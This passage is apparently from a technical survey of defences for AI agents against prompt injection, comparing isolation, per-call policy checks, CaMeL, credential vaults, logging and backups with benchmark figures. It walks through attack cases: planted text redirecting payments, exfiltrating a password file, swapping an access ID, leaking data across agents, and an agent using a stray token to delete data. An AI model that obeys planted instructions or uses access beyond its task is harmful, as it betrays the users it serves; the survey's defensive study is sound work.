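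Estimates of how much isolation impairs performance differ widely. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT lost no functionality and took less than 30% extra time for about three-quarters of queries. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested IsolateGPT on other tasks. When a task needed two tools, it got 37.3% of the tool calls right, compared with 79.3% for an unprotected agent, and it flagged 18.3% of harmless tasks as attacks. Ji and colleagues were comparing it with their own system on tasks they had adapted, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, isolation probably impairs performance more when apps have to work together, which is the main reason to connect several.

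The hub is also a weak point. When Ji and colleagues planted instructions in a document database that the hub consulted, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. *ACE* (2025) criticizes earlier designs for trusting either the apps' descriptions or the model that plans the task. IsolateGPT relies on those descriptions having been vetted, so a failed review weakens it too.

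### A policy check on every call

A run-time policy sits between the model and its tools and permits or refuses each call. It is hard to write rules that distinguish a payment the user wanted from one an attacker wanted when both use the same tool.

#### MetaPermit

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a model to describe each call and fixed rules to decide on it. The model answers five questions by choosing from set values:

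- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does this tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify these arguments?

In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking up the transaction, the agent reads a note in which Eve tells it to pay her instead. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but nothing in Alice's request justifies using Eve's account number, so the rules block the call. The agent receives the reason and can still pay Bob.

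Ma and colleagues tested this on 7,545 attack cases, which combined seven groups of tasks with five styles of injection. They ran the cases on two open-weight models and compared the results with those of CaMeL, a design explained below.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
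| None | 26.49% | 62.37% | 2.85% | 62.77% |
| MetaPermit | 0% | 50.13% | 0.08% | 53.92% |
| CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 0.27% | 25.83% |

The 0.08% was six cases in which the attacker's text appeared in the model's reasoning but no harmful call ran. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, MetaPermit let 1.5% of attacks through.

Most of the lost tasks were open-ended, such as shopping or managing a code repository. Qwen3-235B's completion rate in the three open-ended groups fell from 45–69% to 9–19%. Results were better in the other four groups, perhaps partly because those tasks came from AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Ma and colleagues derived their five questions.

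MetaPermit applies fixed rules to answers that can vary between runs. When the researchers submitted 50 calls 20 times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for a model that judged the calls directly. In another test, they gave MetaPermit 95 malicious calls along with planted text that revealed the rules and asked for favorable answers. The text lowered the risk rating for about 17% of the calls, but MetaPermit refused all 95 because the calls' arguments still didn't match the user's request.

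#### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides what a program may do, and the program can't change that policy. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent on this principle in January 2026. People label each tool in advance, for example as reading personal data or returning unfiltered outside text. SEAgent then tracks the path of information through a task, rather than what the user meant, and compares that path with forbidden patterns.

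One of its policies blocks any path to the `send_email` tool from a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data. That would stop the theft of the password file, provided someone had labelled the document-search tool correctly. It would also stop a user from emailing a bank statement to an accountant, unless the company changed the rule.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, a separate set of 214 tasks:

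| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks blocked by SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

These results look better than MetaPermit's, but they don't show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the policies would have blocked. Many useful tasks involve reading outside text and then acting on it, which SEAgent's main policy forbids. The policy check took less than six milliseconds on average. When the test also used SEAgent's memory component, a one-tool task took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

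### CaMeL: planning before reading

MetaPermit and SEAgent intervene after the model has read the hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the sequence of actions beforehand. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send julie@example.com a summary of the accountant's latest email. A planning model receives only this request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program:

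```python
email = get_latest_email(contact="accountant")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this email", email)
send_email(to="julie@example.com", body=summary)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts that run it:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it, but the planning model never reads it.
2. A second model, the quarantined model, writes the summary. It can't call tools, so a command to find the password file has no effect beyond the text it returns.
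3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before it sends the message, it checks those labels against a policy.

The attacker can distort the summary but can't add a step or change the recipient. The protection is weaker if the recipient's address comes from the email itself. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the address keeps its "untrusted" label, so a policy can block the address from being used.

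Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner requested door access for a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. Planted text replaced her ID with the attacker's, and CaMeL carried out the correct plan with the wrong ID. A policy that rejected IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have locked out the daughter.

#### What CaMeL costs

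The planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, which is hard for weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and one returned no working program in 68% of runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on tasks involving several agents.

| Test | Drop in completed tasks with CaMeL |
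|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open-weight models, no attack | 34.5 points |
| Ma and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7, under attack | 36.9 points |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, under attack | 20.2 points |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five commercial models | 21.6 points |
| The two strongest of those five, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 points |

Stronger models appear to lose less, but the loss also depends on the task. CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests. It also increases running costs because it uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar ratio with GPT-4o, with 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median task.

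In return, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded in Xu and colleagues' tests, 17 of them on a single model. The benefit is harder to measure for the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test even without CaMeL. But that test uses a fixed set of attacks, and the main reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

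#### Where the separation breaks down

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent passed a summary of job applicants to a notification agent. The summary contained planted text. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

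Agents that operate a screen are a poor fit as well, since they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for what might appear, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice to get a click planned for real ones.

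Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, makes all security decisions in code rather than with models. It blocks an agent from sending, paying or deleting anything unless the recipient, amount or object appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an unprotected agent. But it completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defence, and it doesn't control the content of messages.

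### Keeping credentials away from the model

If an access token enters the model's context, an attacker can try to extract it with planted text, and copies may remain in the chat history and logs. A credential vault keeps the token out of the context. The model names a connector and an action, and a separate component attaches the token to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector.

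Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) evaluated a vault sold by their own company, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. On September 27 they ran two experiments, each with one connector, and scored 16 security checks. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that made it held no token. They searched the program's environment and 12 common file locations for the token and did not find it. They also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none received the token.

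All 16 checks passed, but the researchers chose them by hand, so the result can't establish a failure rate. Even in a random sample, 16 passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. The researchers didn't test redirects to other addresses, a compromised destination, or how the vault encrypts what it stores. One of the two connectors didn't work at all, because the vault sent the key in a header and the service required it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but a company could easily make the same mistake.

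In the PocketOS deletion, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. Keeping that token in a vault could have prevented the deletion. A vault would not have helped if the agent had been using a connector with the right to delete volumes, because the vault would have attached the token as usual. Kenney and colleagues rate a vault as barely reducing the risk from a connector with too much access, though these ratings are their own judgments rather than measurements.

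Vaults also put many credentials in one place. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets stored by its users. It advised them to replace their credentials.

### Detection and recovery

#### Logs

A useful log lets an investigator follow one request from the user to its result. For the email assistant, an entry might look like this:

```json
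{
  "request_id": "r-4812",
  "user": "dana",
  "model": "model-name-and-version",
  "tool": "mail/send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "outsider@example.net" },
  "decision": "approved by user",
  "result": "sent"
}
```

The same `request_id` should appear in the entries for the email the assistant read and the file it opened. Without that link, the log records that Dana's account sent a message but not that a stranger's email prompted it. The assistant should also have no access to the log, since an attack like the one on Gmail and Drive may delete the emails involved.

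OpenAI advises plugin developers to remove personal data from logs and to avoid storing raw prompts unless necessary. Kenney and colleagues add that logs should omit authorization headers, cookies and signed web addresses, because any of these could give someone who reads the log access to an account. Without the raw prompts, investigators may not be able to see the exact wording of an attack.

A host's log records the model's tool calls but not what the connector does in response. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test sandbox that also records the requests MCP servers send to outside services. A record like that could have revealed the extra recipient that the Postmark connector added to every email.

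#### Revocation

Revoking a token quickly helps only if someone notices the problem, and Mittwald took eight days to notice. OpenAI recommends alerts for repeated errors and failed logins, but a thief with a valid token may cause neither. An alert for an unusual number of projects opened or files read might be more useful in a case like Mittwald's, though it would cause some false alarms.

#### Backups and reversible actions

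A backup protects data only if the assistant's credentials can't delete it, and at PocketOS they could. Even when the backup survives, a company that backs up only once a night can lose a day's work.

Services can make some actions reversible, as Railway did with its delay on deletions. A mail service could hold an assistant's messages for ten minutes, though this would slow down urgent replies. Once a password file has reached an attacker, no backup or delay can undo the leak, and the victim has to change every password in the file.

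### The email attack, step by step

The table applies these measures to the stranger's email.

| Attack step | What could stop it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The email leads the model to choose a new action | CaMeL, because the plan already exists | A false or slanted summary |
| The document server opens the password file | A sandbox limited to the documents folder | Theft of anything in that folder |
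| The model looks for an access token to steal | A vault | Misuse of the connector through normal calls |
| The assistant tries to email the file to a stranger | MetaPermit or SEAgent | A call that the checker describes or labels wrongly |
| The document server tries to upload the file itself | A list of permitted addresses | An upload through a permitted service |
| The attacker logs in with a stolen token | Revocation | Whatever the attacker did before someone noticed |
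| The assistant deletes the emails to hide the theft | A separate log and a backup | The disclosure itself |

For this assistant, the sandbox is the best place to start. It adds less than half a second at startup, and a document-search server rarely needs files outside its folder. CaMeL would suit an assistant that mostly summarizes and forwards emails, but not one that has to act on whatever requests they contain.

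The results in the table change if the mail connector is malicious, as in the Postmark case. CaMeL would produce the right plan, MetaPermit would approve the right recipient, and the vault would attach the token, but the connector would then secretly send a copy of the email elsewhere. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that plan and policy checks generally rely on tools behaving as described, while sandboxes confine malicious tools without checking whether a call serves the user.

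If the connector runs locally, a proxy could inspect its outgoing requests and reject any with a recipient that wasn't in the model's call. If it runs on the vendor's server, the customer can only limit which mail the connector may read and send.
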